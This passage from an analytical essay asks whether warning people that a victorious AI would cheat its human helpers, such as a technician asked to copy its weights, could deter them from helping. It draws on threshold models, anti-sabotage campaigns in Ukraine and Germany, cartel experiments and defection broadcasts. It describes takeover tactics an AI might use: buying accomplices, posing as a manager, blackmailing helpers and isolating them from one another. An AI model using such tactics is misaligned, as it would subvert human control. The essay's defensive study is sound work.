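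The model of the technician's choice gives thresholds of the same kind. With V = 100, F = 20 and no other payments or harms, someone who trusts the AI to degree k will help once its chance of winning exceeds 20 / (20 + 100k). Suppose the AI starts with a 30% chance, and each accomplice adds ten percentage points. It approaches four people in turn, whose trust in it is 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, and each considers only the AI's chance at that moment. The first person's threshold is about 29%, so he helps. The others have thresholds of about 36%, 44% and 57%, but the AI's chance has risen to 40%, 50% and 60% by the time it approaches them, so they help too, which brings its chance to 70%.

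Suppose instead that the warning reaches the first man beforehand and lowers his trust from 0.5 to 0.4. He now helps only if the AI has at least a 33% chance of winning, so he refuses. The second, third and fourth men then refuse too, although the warning has not changed their opinion of the AI. If the warning comes only after all four have helped, lowering the first man's trust to 0.4 does not stop him from helping again. The AI's chance of winning is then 70%, and he would refuse another request only if his trust fell below 0.09.

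That is the strongest argument for publicising the warning early, while AI victory still looks unlikely. Apolte reaches a similar result for dictators, because the tipping point between general loyalty and general revolt is unstable. If people expect slightly more disloyalty than that, the revolt keeps growing, and if they expect slightly less, it dies away. A government can keep control easily while expectations are below the tipping point, but once they pass it, the government may be unable to impose the punishments it needs.

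A survey of average trust in AI promises would also be a poor guide to whether a campaign was working, because a few unusually willing people can matter more than a shift in everybody else's opinion. Granovetter modelled crowds with the same average threshold of 25 and varied only the spread of thresholds. As the spread increased, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

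There are several reasons to expect this effect to be weaker in practice, and secrecy is probably the most serious. Rioters can see one another, but a helper hides what he has done, and someone who deletes the AI's message hides his refusal too. Granovetter recognised that when choices are hidden, people may not act even after enough others have acted to persuade them. The AI may be the technician's only source of information about the others, and it can tell him that dozens have already agreed. Refusals can discourage the next recruit only if he hears about them, so people would have to report the offers they turned down.

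A refusal also matters less if the AI can ask someone else. Interchangeable helpers have as little leverage as the competing suppliers in Mohseni's model, whereas a coalition that jointly controls the supply cannot be undercut. If ten technicians have the same access, one refusal barely lowers q, but ten might lower it a great deal.

People don't follow their thresholds exactly, either. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran Granovetter's model with a little randomness in each decision. At the lower of their two main noise levels, someone with a threshold of 2% has about a 45% chance of joining in each round when only 1% of the crowd is rioting. Small gaps like the one in Granovetter's second crowd then rarely stop a riot, and riots can start without anyone whose threshold is 0. A single well-placed refusal is therefore less reliable at stopping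 others from joining than the original example suggests. But they also found that randomness matters much more in larger groups, so it may matter less if the AI is approaching only a handful of people.

Refusals to help can spread more easily than decisions to stop helping. Granovetter describes a "reverse bandwagon", in which some rioters leave and others follow. A man who rents the AI a server can likewise stop renting it, but a technician who has copied the AI's weights cannot take them back.

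### What the model leaves out

The most obvious omission is conscience. Many people would refuse to help a hostile AI whatever it offered, and for them k is irrelevant. Others would feel some guilt but might accept a good enough offer. The helper would feel this guilt whoever won, so it enters the formula with the opposite sign to the upfront payment. If he counts it as a loss of 10, it raises k* at q = 0.9 from about 0.02 to 0.13, far more than doubling the punishment does. A quick arrest would have much the same effect if it came well before the struggle was decided.

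Loyalty to colleagues gives a technician another reason to refuse, but one who has grown attached to the AI may enjoy helping it. Apolte allows for rebels of this sort, who value having taken part whether or not the rebellion succeeds. Their satisfaction doesn't depend on the AI keeping its promise, so if it is great enough, they will help without expecting any reward from the AI.

The model also assumes that the technician can put numbers on his beliefs and act on them consistently. Real people misjudge q and k, and may persuade themselves that the AI will cheat everyone except them. An error of a few percentage points seldom changes the decision when the break-even belief is 0.8, but when it is 0.02, slight overoptimism is enough to make someone help when, given his own values and a realistic view of the odds, he should have refused.

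## What happened when people were warned that Russian handlers discard their recruits?

Thousands of Ukrainians have reported offers somewhat like the technician's. Since 2024, Russian intelligence officers have used messaging apps to offer strangers money for setting fire to army cars, photographing military sites and, later, delivering bombs. The Ukrainian and German governments have warned the public that these officers, known as handlers, treat the people they hire as expendable. These warnings are the closest real equivalent to warning people about an AI's promises, although the handlers pay within days rather than after winning a war.

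Many of the recruits are close to being opportunistic helpers. Olena Semikina, an adviser to the head of Ukraine's security service, said they act mainly for money, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*. The service's spokesman, Artem Dekhtiarenko, said in a Financial Times report that the Irish Times carried in June 2025 that hardly any Ukrainians still sympathised with Russia, so the handlers had switched to offering cash. He said most recruits acted knowingly, though some had been tricked. The handlers promised them between $100 and $1,000.

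### Germany's "disposable agents"

Germany's campaign began on 2 September 2025 under the slogan "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!" ("Don't become a disposable agent!"). The federal criminal police, the BKA (2025), ran it with the domestic, foreign and military intelligence services. In a joint press release, they said they wanted social media users to ignore recruitment attempts and report them to the authorities.

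The agencies explained that recruits commit crimes without any training, sometimes for a little money and often without knowing who has hired them or why. Newsday quoted the police as saying that recruits are "used" and then "thrown away". The agencies also threatened recruits with prison, for up to ten years in especially serious cases. According to Newsday, the ten-year maximum applied to espionage, and the maximum for sabotage was five years.

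The agencies accepted that some recruits get their money, so "thrown away" is better understood as describing what happens afterwards, when the handler has no further use for the recruit and no reason to protect him from the police. That is easier to defend than a claim that he will never be paid, but it may not worry someone who only wants the cash and doesn't expect to get caught.

### Ukraine's "Burn the FSB-man"

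Ukraine's campaign is larger and much more frightening. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) runs it with the National Police under the name "Burn the FSB-man", referring to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). In mid-December 2024, they launched a Telegram chatbot for reporting recruitment attempts.

An early campaign film about prison follows a boy and a girl who accept a job from FSB handlers and end up in SSU custody. The SSU said that it and the police had detained more than 450 people over arson attacks in 2024, and that these people had received criminal charges instead of "easy money".

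Then handlers began killing recruits. In early February 2025, a 15-year-old boy in the Kharkiv region took a taxi to a National Guard unit, posing as a courier with a parcel. According to the SSU, his handlers tracked him through his phone and, when he arrived, detonated the bomb he was carrying, killing him and a soldier.

On 11 March, two friends aged 15 and 17 were carrying a bomb through the city of Ivano-Frankivsk when it exploded. They had answered an advertisement promising $1,700, according to TVP World's *Russia blows up two Ukrainian teens recruited for terror attack*. The older boy died, and *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage* reports that the younger lost both legs. (Euromaidan Press swapped their ages.) The SSU said the handlers had also detonated a second bomb in the flat they had paid the boys to rent. It warned that Russia was disposing of its recruits as "unnecessary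 witnesses", and that a stranger who asks someone to take a bag to a police station or army recruitment office wants that person dead.

These accounts come from the SSU, which is at war with the people it accuses, but they gave the campaign a specific message. At a school in Kyiv, Dekhtiarenko told pupils that anyone who worked for a Russian handler would either be killed or maimed by the bomb or go to prison, because the SSU and the police find all the perpetrators. Officials also sent mass text messages, put up billboards and showed warnings on trains. Oleksandr Usyk, a heavyweight boxing champion, spoke to pupils during online lessons.

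In the earlier model, the first two outcomes are extra harm from betrayal (B) and the third is punishment (F). The campaign also tried to lower recruits' confidence that they would be paid (k). If a boy turned down an offer after the lecture, nobody could tell which of these had changed his mind. Some pupils may have refused simply because they had learned the law. According to Факты ICTV's *Поджоги, взрывчатка и диверсии* (2026), handlers often tell teenagers that they are too young to be punished, although in Ukraine criminal responsibility for certain serious crimes begins at 14.

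### Did fewer children agree to help?

The Irish Times reported that the SSU arrested more than 700 people for espionage, arson and bomb plots between the spring of 2024 and June 2025. About 175 of them were under 18. Later that summer, Vasyl Bohdan, who leads the police department for preventing youth crime, said that the campaigns were working. In the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them*, he said that the number of children recruited had fallen "exponentially" over the past year, and that more were telling the police when someone tried to recruit them.

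The timing doesn't fit the betrayal warning well. A few months earlier, Bohdan had said that the recruitment of children peaked in the spring of 2024, according to UNN's *Recruitment of teenagers by Russians*. That was more than half a year before the chatbot opened and almost a year before the first of these killings. A deputy police chief said in Ukrinform's *Police receive over 130 reports of Russian intel attempting to recruit minors* that police had begun working with schools and the media during 2024. Those earlier lessons may have helped, but they couldn't have cited boys who had not yet died. Governments also tend to launch campaigns when a problem is at its worst, and it often shrinks afterward anyway.

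Some of the later figures do look like a steep fall. Bohdan said that 62 children took part in sabotage between January and early July 2025, according to Kohanets and Frolova's *Police Disclosed Number of Russian-Directed Terror Attacks Involving Recruited Ukrainian Children*. Charter97's *Киев срывает попытки России вербовать мирных жителей* (2026), a translation of an Atlantic Council article, reports that only 69 minors were detained in all of 2025. If the two figures measure the same thing, very few children were caught in the second half of the year.

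But the SSU's own totals suggest that child recruitment rose again in 2026, to well above its 2025 level. According to Факты ICTV, the SSU told Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, that Russia had recruited 365 minors in 2024–2026. Subtracting the roughly 175 arrested by June 2025 leaves about 190. At most 69 of those can be from 2025, so at least 120 would be from 2026.

The agencies are more likely to be counting different things, though a fall followed by a rebound is possible. Prosecutors told Radio Svoboda that only 45 minors recruited by Russia had been formally named as suspects since the full-scale invasion, and that courts had convicted 23 of them. With official counts as far apart as 45 and 365, nobody can confirm an exponential fall from the published numbers.

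Another test is whether children became a smaller share of recruits, since much of the campaign took place in schools. They made up about a quarter of those arrested by June 2025 and about 21% of those detained during 2025, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The 365 minors reported by the SSU were 26.4% of everyone recruited in 2024–2026. There is no sign in these shares that children responded to the warnings better than adults did, but both groups may have become harder to recruit.

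Figures for attacks by people of all ages are mixed too. Charter97 reports 558 arson attacks in 2024 and 369 in 2025, a fall of about a third. Kravchenko says in *Over 30 terrorist attacks and 11 poisonings of military personnel* that terrorist attacks organised through Ukrainian recruits rose from 9 to 61 over the same period, of which police stopped 27 in preparation. By August 2026, the police and SSU had registered another 31 and prevented 14 more. The fall in arson may be partly because handlers wanted bombings instead, so it doesn't show that they had run out of willing people.

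By its broadest count, the SSU recorded more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026 by early August. It says that it and the police solved 249 of these cases and prevented 84. These figures mostly reflect how well the police did their job. The warning failed whenever a recruit accepted the work, even if investigators then prevented the attack.

### What the reports to the police can show

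Officials often cite the growing number of reports as evidence that the campaign works. The chatbot had received more than 1,300 reports early on and over 5,000 by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press. The number of children who had told the police they had been approached rose from 74 in the summer of 2025 to 260 by August 2026, according to Kravchenko.

Running totals like these can only go up, and they could grow faster because handlers contacted more people or because the chatbot made reporting easier. The authorities also gave people other reasons to come forward. The SSU and police rewarded two boys from the city of Kryvyi Rih, aged 14 and 17, for reporting offers to burn army cars. Bohdan's officers told children that going to the police would count in their favour even if they had already done something for a handler who was now blackmailing them. Some children may therefore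 have reported an offer because they wanted a reward or needed help, without considering whether the handler would betray them.

Above all, a report doesn't show what the person would have done without the campaign. Someone who messages the SSU about a suspicious offer may never have been tempted by it. To find out whether the warning changed anyone's decision, police could have visited schools in some districts a few months before others and compared how many pupils handlers recruited in the two groups. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for either country, though researchers have compared groups in other attempts to sow distrust among accomplices.

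The reports are still useful. The police say that children's reports helped prevent attacks, and the SSU used the Kryvyi Rih boys' information to identify their handlers. A reporting chatbot also reveals some refusals that would usually stay hidden. If the technician could easily report the AI's message, the people guarding the data centre would learn of the danger even if the warning had not influenced his refusal.

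### Germany's verdict on its own campaign

In May 2026, members of the German parliament asked the government how effective "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!" had been. The government replied in *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that the campaign had achieved its goal by attracting public attention. In September 2025, the agencies had also wanted people to reject and report offers, but the government gave no figures for either.

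Outsiders would struggle to do better with public information. The government refused to say how many recruitment attempts it knew of, even in a classified reply. It also couldn't count the federal investigations, because prosecutors don't record whether a suspect was a disposable agent, and someone would have to search the files by hand. It did say the security agencies were receiving more tips about Russian spying and sabotage, but a campaign that asks for tips should produce more of them whether or not there is more sabotage.

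Even good figures on recruitment would now be hard to interpret. In April 2026, Germany raised the standard penalty for working for a foreign intelligence service. It had been a fine or up to five years in prison, and is now six months to ten years in prison. If recruitment fell afterwards, the longer sentences might be the cause rather than the warnings. The government expects foreign services to keep using untrained recruits, because they cost little and hide who ordered the attack.

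### Recruiters who pretend to be someone else

A warning about Russian handlers can only deter people who realise they are dealing with one. Bohdan said that most of the children didn't understand what was happening, and some thought they were playing a game. The German government said that social media users can't tell at first glance whether an account belongs to a foreign intelligence service, though the tasks they are given may make them suspicious.

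Handlers have increasingly exploited this. By June 2025, the SSU was warning that Russian agents were posing as Ukrainian officials to trick or pressure children into sabotage. In 2026, it uncovered dozens of similar attempts by handlers posing as SSU or police officers. Some sent forged summonses with senior officials' signatures (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainians think their own security service is calling—it’s Russia recruiting saboteurs*, 2026).

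The original warning would have been little use in one case near Kyiv. UA.News' *Russia recruited teenagers to carry out sabotage operations in the Kyiv region* reports that two teenage boys met what they thought were girls in Telegram dating chats. A man claiming to be an SSU officer then told the boys that the girls had been arrested for treason, and that they could avoid charges themselves by helping the investigation. The 17-year-old set several trucks on fire before the real SSU detained him. He could have believed everything Dekhtiarenko said about Russian handlers and still done it, because he thought he was obeying the SSU, which had issued the warning.

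The SSU has changed its message in response. In early August 2026, it began a new phase of the campaign, described in its *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*, which mainly warns that a handler may pose as an employer, a volunteer, a police officer or someone on a dating site. Officials haven't dropped the older message, and in June 2026 the head of the National Police was still calling recruits "expendable assets", according to The Public's *Russian security services are recruiting women to carry out assassinations*.

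There is little evidence that the warning forced handlers to stop making honest offers. Criminals were already using fake SSU calls to extort money, and Kravchenko reports that the police have 449 such fraud cases. Handlers may have copied the method because it worked, and because it reaches people who would never have taken Russian money.

An AI would have the same option. If a campaign made the technician suspicious of rewards from AIs, the AI could pose as his manager instead. He would then be helping the AI without knowing it, so the campaign would need to teach him to check who sent the request.

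### No earlier victims to point to

Ukrainian officials could tell pupils about a boy their age whom a handler had blown up. They had good grounds for the strongest version of the warning, that helpers may fare worse than people who refuse, at least when the job involved a bomb. A campaigner warning about AI can offer only a forecast, because an AI victory would happen at most once, and by the time anyone saw how the AI treated its helpers, it would be too late to warn the others.

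An AI might cheat some helpers before it won, and campaigners could publicise those cases. But the cases would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards, and a sensible AI would try to avoid creating any. If it promptly gave helpers the small rewards it owed them while it still needed people, its record would make the campaigners' forecast look wrong until it won.

The threat of prison doesn't carry over completely either. A Ukrainian recruit can expect the police to look for him within days, whatever happens in the war, whereas a technician who expects the AI to win has little fear of a court. The technician also understands what he is being asked to do, unlike a 15-year-old who thinks he has found easy work. He is therefore a better audience for an argument about the AI's motives, but lessons that helped children recognise a trap may do little for him.

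Publicity can also make recruiting harder for the Russian handlers, because they will need new recruits next month and some candidates will have heard about Ivano-Frankivsk. That gives the handlers at least a weak reason to keep their recruits alive. A victorious AI would not have even that reason, so the technician has better grounds for distrust than the boys did, but there is no earlier helper whose death would make him feel it.

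## Does sowing distrust among accomplices reduce crime and rebellion?

The German and Ukrainian campaigns had no comparison groups, but studies in a laboratory, a Central African insurgency and the market for hired cyberattacks did. Those studies give some support to the idea that distrust keeps people out of a conspiracy, but the best evidence concerns betrayals that could happen within minutes.

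### Partners who could profit by informing

Companies that secretly fix prices have a problem much like the technician's. No court will enforce their agreement, so each has to trust the others not to cheat or go to the authorities. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) had 256 students in Rome play a game based on this problem.

A computer paired the students as rival firms. After each round, there was a 15% chance that the pairing would end. Each student earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. But if one charged 7 and the other charged 9, the first earned 296 and the second earned 20. Before choosing, the two could spend half a minute agreeing on a price. Doing so made them a cartel, which could be fined.

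In some groups, a student who reported the cartel paid the same fine as the partner. Other groups had a leniency rule, under which a student who was the only one to report paid nothing and the partner paid the full fine. If both reported, each paid half.

The most useful comparison is between two groups, one with leniency and one without, in which the authorities never discovered a cartel by themselves. The fine was 1,000 points, but nobody would pay it unless one of the pair informed. The share of decisions in which students tried to form a cartel was 25.8 percentage points lower with leniency. Nobody had told these students that their partners were treacherous, but they could see from the rules that anyone who undercut the agreed price would do well to inform too. Students in the leniency group secretly reported the cartel all 20 times they undercut an agreed price, compared with once in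 186 times in the other group.

Bigoni and colleagues call the least confidence in a partner that makes collusion worthwhile the "demand for trust". Let a be how much better off a student is for having cheated too, if the partner cheats. Let b be how much better off the student is for keeping the agreement, if the partner keeps it. The student should keep it only if the chance of the partner doing so is at least

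a / (a + b).

Suppose cheating means charging 7 instead of 9 and ends cooperation for the rest of the pairing. With the game's payoffs, b is about 337 points. Without leniency, a is 151, so a student needs to be about 31% sure that the partner will cooperate. With leniency, a student who cooperates with a cheat pays the whole fine of 1,000, while two cheats who both inform pay 500 each. This adds 500 to a and raises the required confidence to about 66%.

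This threshold corresponds to the technician's break-even belief, k*. The warning about AI is meant to lower his trust, whereas leniency raises the threshold, so it can work even on someone whose opinion of his partner hasn't changed.

The experiment doesn't really test whether fear of betrayal deterred students more than fines did, because the fine was what a betrayed partner lost. With leniency in place, the researchers compared a fine of 1,000 and a 2% chance of discovery with a fine of 200 and a 10% chance. The average penalty from discovery was the same, but attempts to collude were 9.3 percentage points more common with the smaller fine. Leniency did weaken the effect of the authorities' own detective work. Raising the chance of discovery from zero to 2% cut attempts by 16 points under the ordinary rule but by only 2.9 points under leniency, and the smaller drop could easily be due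 to chance.

So students feared betrayal when they stood to lose a lot from it, as the earlier model would predict. This is a problem for the AI warning, because its least supported claim is that helpers would suffer extra harm.

Informing could also hold cartels together. When the fine was 200, the chance of discovery was 10% and informers got no leniency, students chose to talk to their partners 59% of the time. When the researchers removed the option to inform, the figure fell to 31.8%. Students probably saw informing as a way to punish a partner who cheated, which made agreements safer to enter. An AI could likewise keep evidence of what the technician had done and threaten to release it if he backed out. The threat would be much weaker if he could confess without going to prison.

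The experiment was limited by its two-member cartels and small stakes, with students taking home about €24 on average. It also seems to have run only one session for each of the eight sets of rules, since it had 256 students in sessions of 32. Students changed partners within their session, so a few early betrayals could have made everyone in it less trusting. The statistical analysis allows for repeated decisions by the same student and the same pair, but it can't fully separate the effect of a rule from the peculiarities of the only session that played under it.

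*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), which reports a companion experiment, found that leniency reduced the number of cartels but stabilised those that survived. The later experiment showed a similar pattern. When the authorities never discovered cartels themselves, students who had talked to each other charged an average of 7.93 with leniency and 6.76 without it. The researchers suggest that members kept to their agreements because they expected prices to drop after a report. Alternatively, doubtful students may have stayed out, leaving pairs who trusted each other more. If an AI needs only three or four accomplices, a campaign that deterred doubtful people could leave it with the most dependable candidates.

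### Fighters who heard that they could go home

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) is a rebel group from northern Uganda, notorious for abducting children and making them fight. In 2000, Uganda offered amnesty to members who gave up violence, but many were still afraid to return. Local radio stations began broadcasting to them. After 2008, when the group had scattered across the borderlands of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, the United Nations and aid groups helped extend the broadcasts there.

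Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018), in *The Reach of Radio*, measured the broadcasts' effects. Stations weren't placed at random, so simply comparing areas with and without them could mislead. But hills can block FM signals in one valley and not the next, so the researchers could use differences in reception that had nothing to do with the war. They divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and followed each from 2008 to 2015, while 19 stations started or expanded their broadcasts.

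About 20 more minutes of messages a day reduced deaths by 3% and increased the number of people returning from the LRA by 1%. More than an hour a day had a larger effect, reducing deaths by almost 15% and increasing returns by 6%. Over the whole period, Armand and colleagues credit the broadcasts with 520 of the 2,073 returns in their data and with preventing between 2,222 and 2,586 deaths. These figures come from a working paper that preceded the 2020 journal article. As a check, the researchers scattered imaginary stations across the map and found that living within range of one made no difference. But the LRA also looted more in response to the broadcasts, apparently because it had lost people and needed supplies.

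This is the strongest evidence that a message can draw people out of an armed group, but the fighters mostly heard reassurance. Parents told their children they would be forgiven. Former fighters said they were healthy and free, and explained where to surrender. One told LRA commanders to bring their soldiers to the Ugandan army or the UN, because "There is nothing bad they do to people here." In Invisible Children's *A come home message to Joseph Kony* (2013), a commander who had escaped after 15 years tells Kony, the LRA's leader, "I cannot intimidate you into defecting". Armand and colleagues describe family appeals, interviews and directions for surrender, but no effort to persuade fighters that Kony would cheat them.

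The fighters distrusted the government and doubted that the amnesty was real, so the speakers tried to remove that doubt. A similar campaign aimed at the technician would spend less time on the AI's dishonesty and more on what would happen to him if he came forward.

The broadcasts mixed information about the amnesty with appeals to family feeling, so nobody can say which part worked. The researchers also couldn't observe who was listening. In their survey of former fighters in northern Congo, 67% said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to return, but the survey left out everyone who heard them and stayed. And unlike the technician, who is a volunteer and would be giving up a fortune, many of the LRA's members were captives who may have wanted to leave for years and lacked only a safe way to do it.

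The broadcasts' effect also seems to have depended on what people could earn elsewhere. They had more effect when the world price of cotton was high and less when the price of groundnut oil was high. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the researchers couldn't determine why. High cotton prices may have meant work for those who came home, while high groundnut oil prices may have made groundnuts worth stealing.

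### The ransomware group that lied

LockBit was a criminal business that supplied ransomware to hackers it called affiliates, who carried out the attacks. In February 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency and police forces from other countries took over its systems. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* describes how they also seized the website where LockBit had threatened to publish stolen files and used it to publish information about LockBit.

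The operation against LockBit was meant partly to discredit the group. In the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, from May 2024, the agency's head, Graeme Biggar, said the operation had degraded LockBit's "credibility among the criminal community". The agency had identified 194 affiliates and reported that up to 114 had paid thousands to join and never made any money. It said only 69 had been active since February, and LockBit's average monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%.

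These figures are weak evidence that LockBit betrayed its affiliates. The agency counted 148 affiliates who had built an attack, so 46 of the 114 who earned nothing had never built one. Another 29 had built attacks but never negotiated with a victim, and 39 had negotiated but apparently received no ransom. The figures make joining LockBit look like a poor investment, but they don't show that LockBit kept money it owed its affiliates.

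Most of the lies the agency exposed were told to victims. LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid, and its decryption tools sometimes failed. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit's leader apologised and announced that he had expelled the attacker, but the affiliate stayed until the police operation and built another 127 attacks. A hacker might well conclude that the leader was a liar, but also that he looked after people who brought in business. Affiliates were probably more alarmed that LockBit had let the police obtain its records of them.

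The fall from 194 to 69 may also be smaller than it looks. The 194 are everyone the agency had identified up to February 2024, and some of them may have stopped working for LockBit long before then. A fair comparison would be between the 69 and the number active in an equally long period just before the operation.

Even if most of the decline is real, publicity was only one of several possible causes. The police had seized LockBit's servers and obtained more than 2,500 decryption keys. In May, the UK, the US and Australia imposed sanctions on its leader, and the US offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. On 1 October, the police announced several more arrests, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*. An affiliate who didn't care whether LockBit was honest could still have left out of fear of arrest or because the software no longer worked properly.

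Nobody outside the investigation appears to have published a count of affiliates to compare with the agency's. Bassill points out in *Operation Cronos* that LockBit was back online and claiming new victims within a month. The agency says LockBit padded its new site with old victims and with attacks that used other groups' software. Adversary Wire's *LockBit Resurgence*, an unsigned briefing that deserves some caution, reports that affiliates kept working under the LockBit name into 2026. If so, learning that the group had lied to its victims and lost its secrets did not deter every affiliate.

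### Adverts about the law

Warnings that don't mention betrayal are a useful comparison, because they show the effect of just telling people that what they are about to do is illegal and risky. The best-studied examples concern "booters", websites that knock someone else's website or internet connection offline for a fee. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many of the customers are young people who play video games.

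From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts aimed at people in the UK who searched for services selling denial-of-service attacks. It used the adverts to tell them that these attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared attacks on targets in the UK with attacks on targets in the US, where Google didn't show the adverts. During 2017, attacks had been rising in both countries, with trend slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1. Attacks in the UK stayed level until August and then jumped.

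Some police operations had larger effects, but those faded. When the FBI seized 15 booter web addresses in December 2018 and announced three arrests, recorded attacks worldwide fell by about a third for ten weeks. Sentencing booter operators had no consistent effect. By comparison, a cheap advert that kept attacks level for seven or eight months seems like good value.

Later campaigns did not clearly repeat the success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) examined seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using similar countries without adverts for comparison. Relative to the comparison countries, attacks fell by 36.1% in Portugal and rose by 29.6% during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other five results ranged from a fall of 26.9% to a rise of 14.1%, and none was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

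Moneva and Leukfeldt offer a plausible explanation for the difference. While the original British adverts were running, officers were also visiting the homes of young people who had bought booter services and inviting them to workshops. Those visits, alone or combined with the adverts, may have caused the flattening. Both sets of researchers also had to count attacks according to the victim's country, and an unpublished analysis of one booter suggests that only about half of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. The researchers could therefore have missed a modest effect on Dutch customers.

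The Cambridge researchers behind much of this work have since returned to studying takedowns. FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025) describes their latest paper, on the aftermath of a worldwide operation against booters. There appears to be no newer test of the adverts.

These studies don't show whether warnings about betrayal work better than warnings about the law, because none of them tested both kinds of warning on similar people facing the same temptation. The students in Rome risked points in a game, the LRA's fighters risked their lives, and the booter customers risked a visit from the police.

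### What a warning about AI could borrow

In the clearest successes, the leniency rule and the radio broadcasts, people had good reason to believe what they learned and a safe way out. The leniency rule also made betrayal an immediate danger, since a partner could inform in the same round. Only the laboratory researchers deliberately varied any of these conditions, so their importance is a reasonable guess.

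It would be difficult to convince people by the radio stations' method. Writing about the LRA, Good Authority argues that recordings of recent defectors had a powerful effect because fighters identified closely with their former comrades. An AI campaign would have no such witnesses, but the students in Rome didn't need any. They worked out what a partner would do from what the partner stood to gain. A campaigner can ask the technician what the AI would gain by paying him, and he can work out the answer without trusting the campaigner.

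Governments and employers could do more to provide a safe way out than to meet the other conditions. If the technician has only received the AI's message, he can report it and lose only the promised reward. If he has already copied the weights, he needs to know that he can confess without spending years in prison. A legal guarantee of immunity would be credible in the strict sense, because courts could hold the government to it as long as the courts still functioned. The LRA's experience suggests that passing such a law would not be enough. Uganda passed an amnesty in 2000, but fighters stayed in the bush until people they trusted told them it was genuine. Immunity would also mean less to someone who already expected the AI to win.

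The warning is weakest on timing, because the AI's betrayal of the technician may be years away, whereas a student could lose 1,000 points before the end of the round. If the AI had recruited several people, immunity for whoever reports first might create a more immediate risk of betrayal, because any of them could go to the police tomorrow. The AI could reduce that risk by dealing with each helper separately, so that none could name the others. Even then, one confession would alert investigators, who might find the other helpers through the AI's messages.

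Police can also make offenders fear betrayal by raising doubts about who runs the services they use. After taking over a booter called DigitalStress, the National Crime Agency left its customers the message, "We are watching you. Is it worth it?" Customers looking for a replacement then have to wonder who is running it. An AI company could create the same doubt by occasionally sending its staff fake offers from a supposed rogue AI, and telling them in advance that it does so. A technician who received an offer of a fortune would then have to consider that it might have come from his own security department. He would have reason to hesitate even if he was sure that a victorious AI would pay.

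## Do people believe that they will be the one betrayed?

The technician could believe everything a campaigner tells him about victorious AIs and still copy the weights because he thinks he will be the exception. If he expects the AI to win, he can break even on the gamble even if he thinks his chance of being rewarded is only 2%, so he may go ahead even after a warning convinces him that most helpers will get nothing. People often think that general dangers don't apply to them. But they also hate being cheated, which works in the campaigner's favour.

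### Bad things happen to other people

Psychologists use the term "unrealistic optimism" for the tendency to think oneself luckier or safer than others. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how much their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. Overall, the students thought they were more likely than average to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Some of them were surely right, but it is hard to see how all of them could be.

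*Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011) demonstrates that unbiased answers can produce the same result for purely statistical reasons. An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose one student in a group of twenty will develop an illness, and all twenty know who it will be. They compare their own risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3. Nineteen correctly answer −3 and one correctly answers +3. The average answer is −2.7, which looks very optimistic although every answer is correct. The scale doesn't let the one student report that his risk is twenty times the average. So if most employees at an AI company rated themselves less likely than their colleagues to fall for a false promise, that alone wouldn't prove they were fooling themselves.

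Researchers also disagree about whether people revise their beliefs less after bad news about themselves than after good news. If people do, the warning would change the technician's beliefs less than an equally well-supported reassurance would. If they don't, the campaigner only has to overcome the technician's initial optimism.

### Migrants who had heard the stories

More direct evidence comes from Nepal, where many people leave home to find work and traffickers force some of them into unpaid labour or prostitution. In *Reducing Vulnerability to Human Trafficking*, a survey of ten districts, Archer, Boittin and Mo (2016) found that 41% of people who had moved away for work had heard stories of such deception before they left. They also asked how much the stories had worried these migrants when they were deciding whether to go, and the answers resemble things the technician might tell himself.

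| What the migrant thought of the stories | Share | What the technician might think |
|---|---|---|
| They weren't true | 19.6% | "The AI will pay its helpers" |
| They were true, but it couldn't happen to me | 51.8% | "It will cheat the others" |
| They were worrying, but I trusted others to protect me | 18.0% | "Someone will stand up for me" |
| They were worrying, but I needed the money | 10.6% | "I'll take the chance" |

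Better evidence about AIs' goals would mainly help with the first group. More than half of the migrants already believed the stories but did not expect the same to happen to them.

But these figures don't show that warnings fail. The survey put the question only to people who had gone, so the figures leave out anyone the stories had frightened into staying home. The migrants were also recalling an old decision, and those who came back safely may have forgotten how worried they were.

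Many of the migrants who expected to be fine were right. Only 1.2% of everyone surveyed described themselves as victims of trafficking. Archer and colleagues treat that figure with caution, and indirect questioning suggested that employers had forced 9.6% to work without pay. Even at that higher rate, a migrant who expected to be fine would usually have been right.

The technician would be making a much bigger mistake if he exempted himself, since the forecast is that the AI would cheat nearly everyone. It may also be a harder mistake to make, because a person can easily imagine escaping a danger that catches one traveller in ten but needs a special reason to expect to escape one that catches everybody. Saying that "some helpers" will go unrewarded encourages each listener to expect to be one of the others, whereas pointing out that no helper would have any power over the AI gives him no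 reason to think he would be an exception.

### Teaching people about a danger

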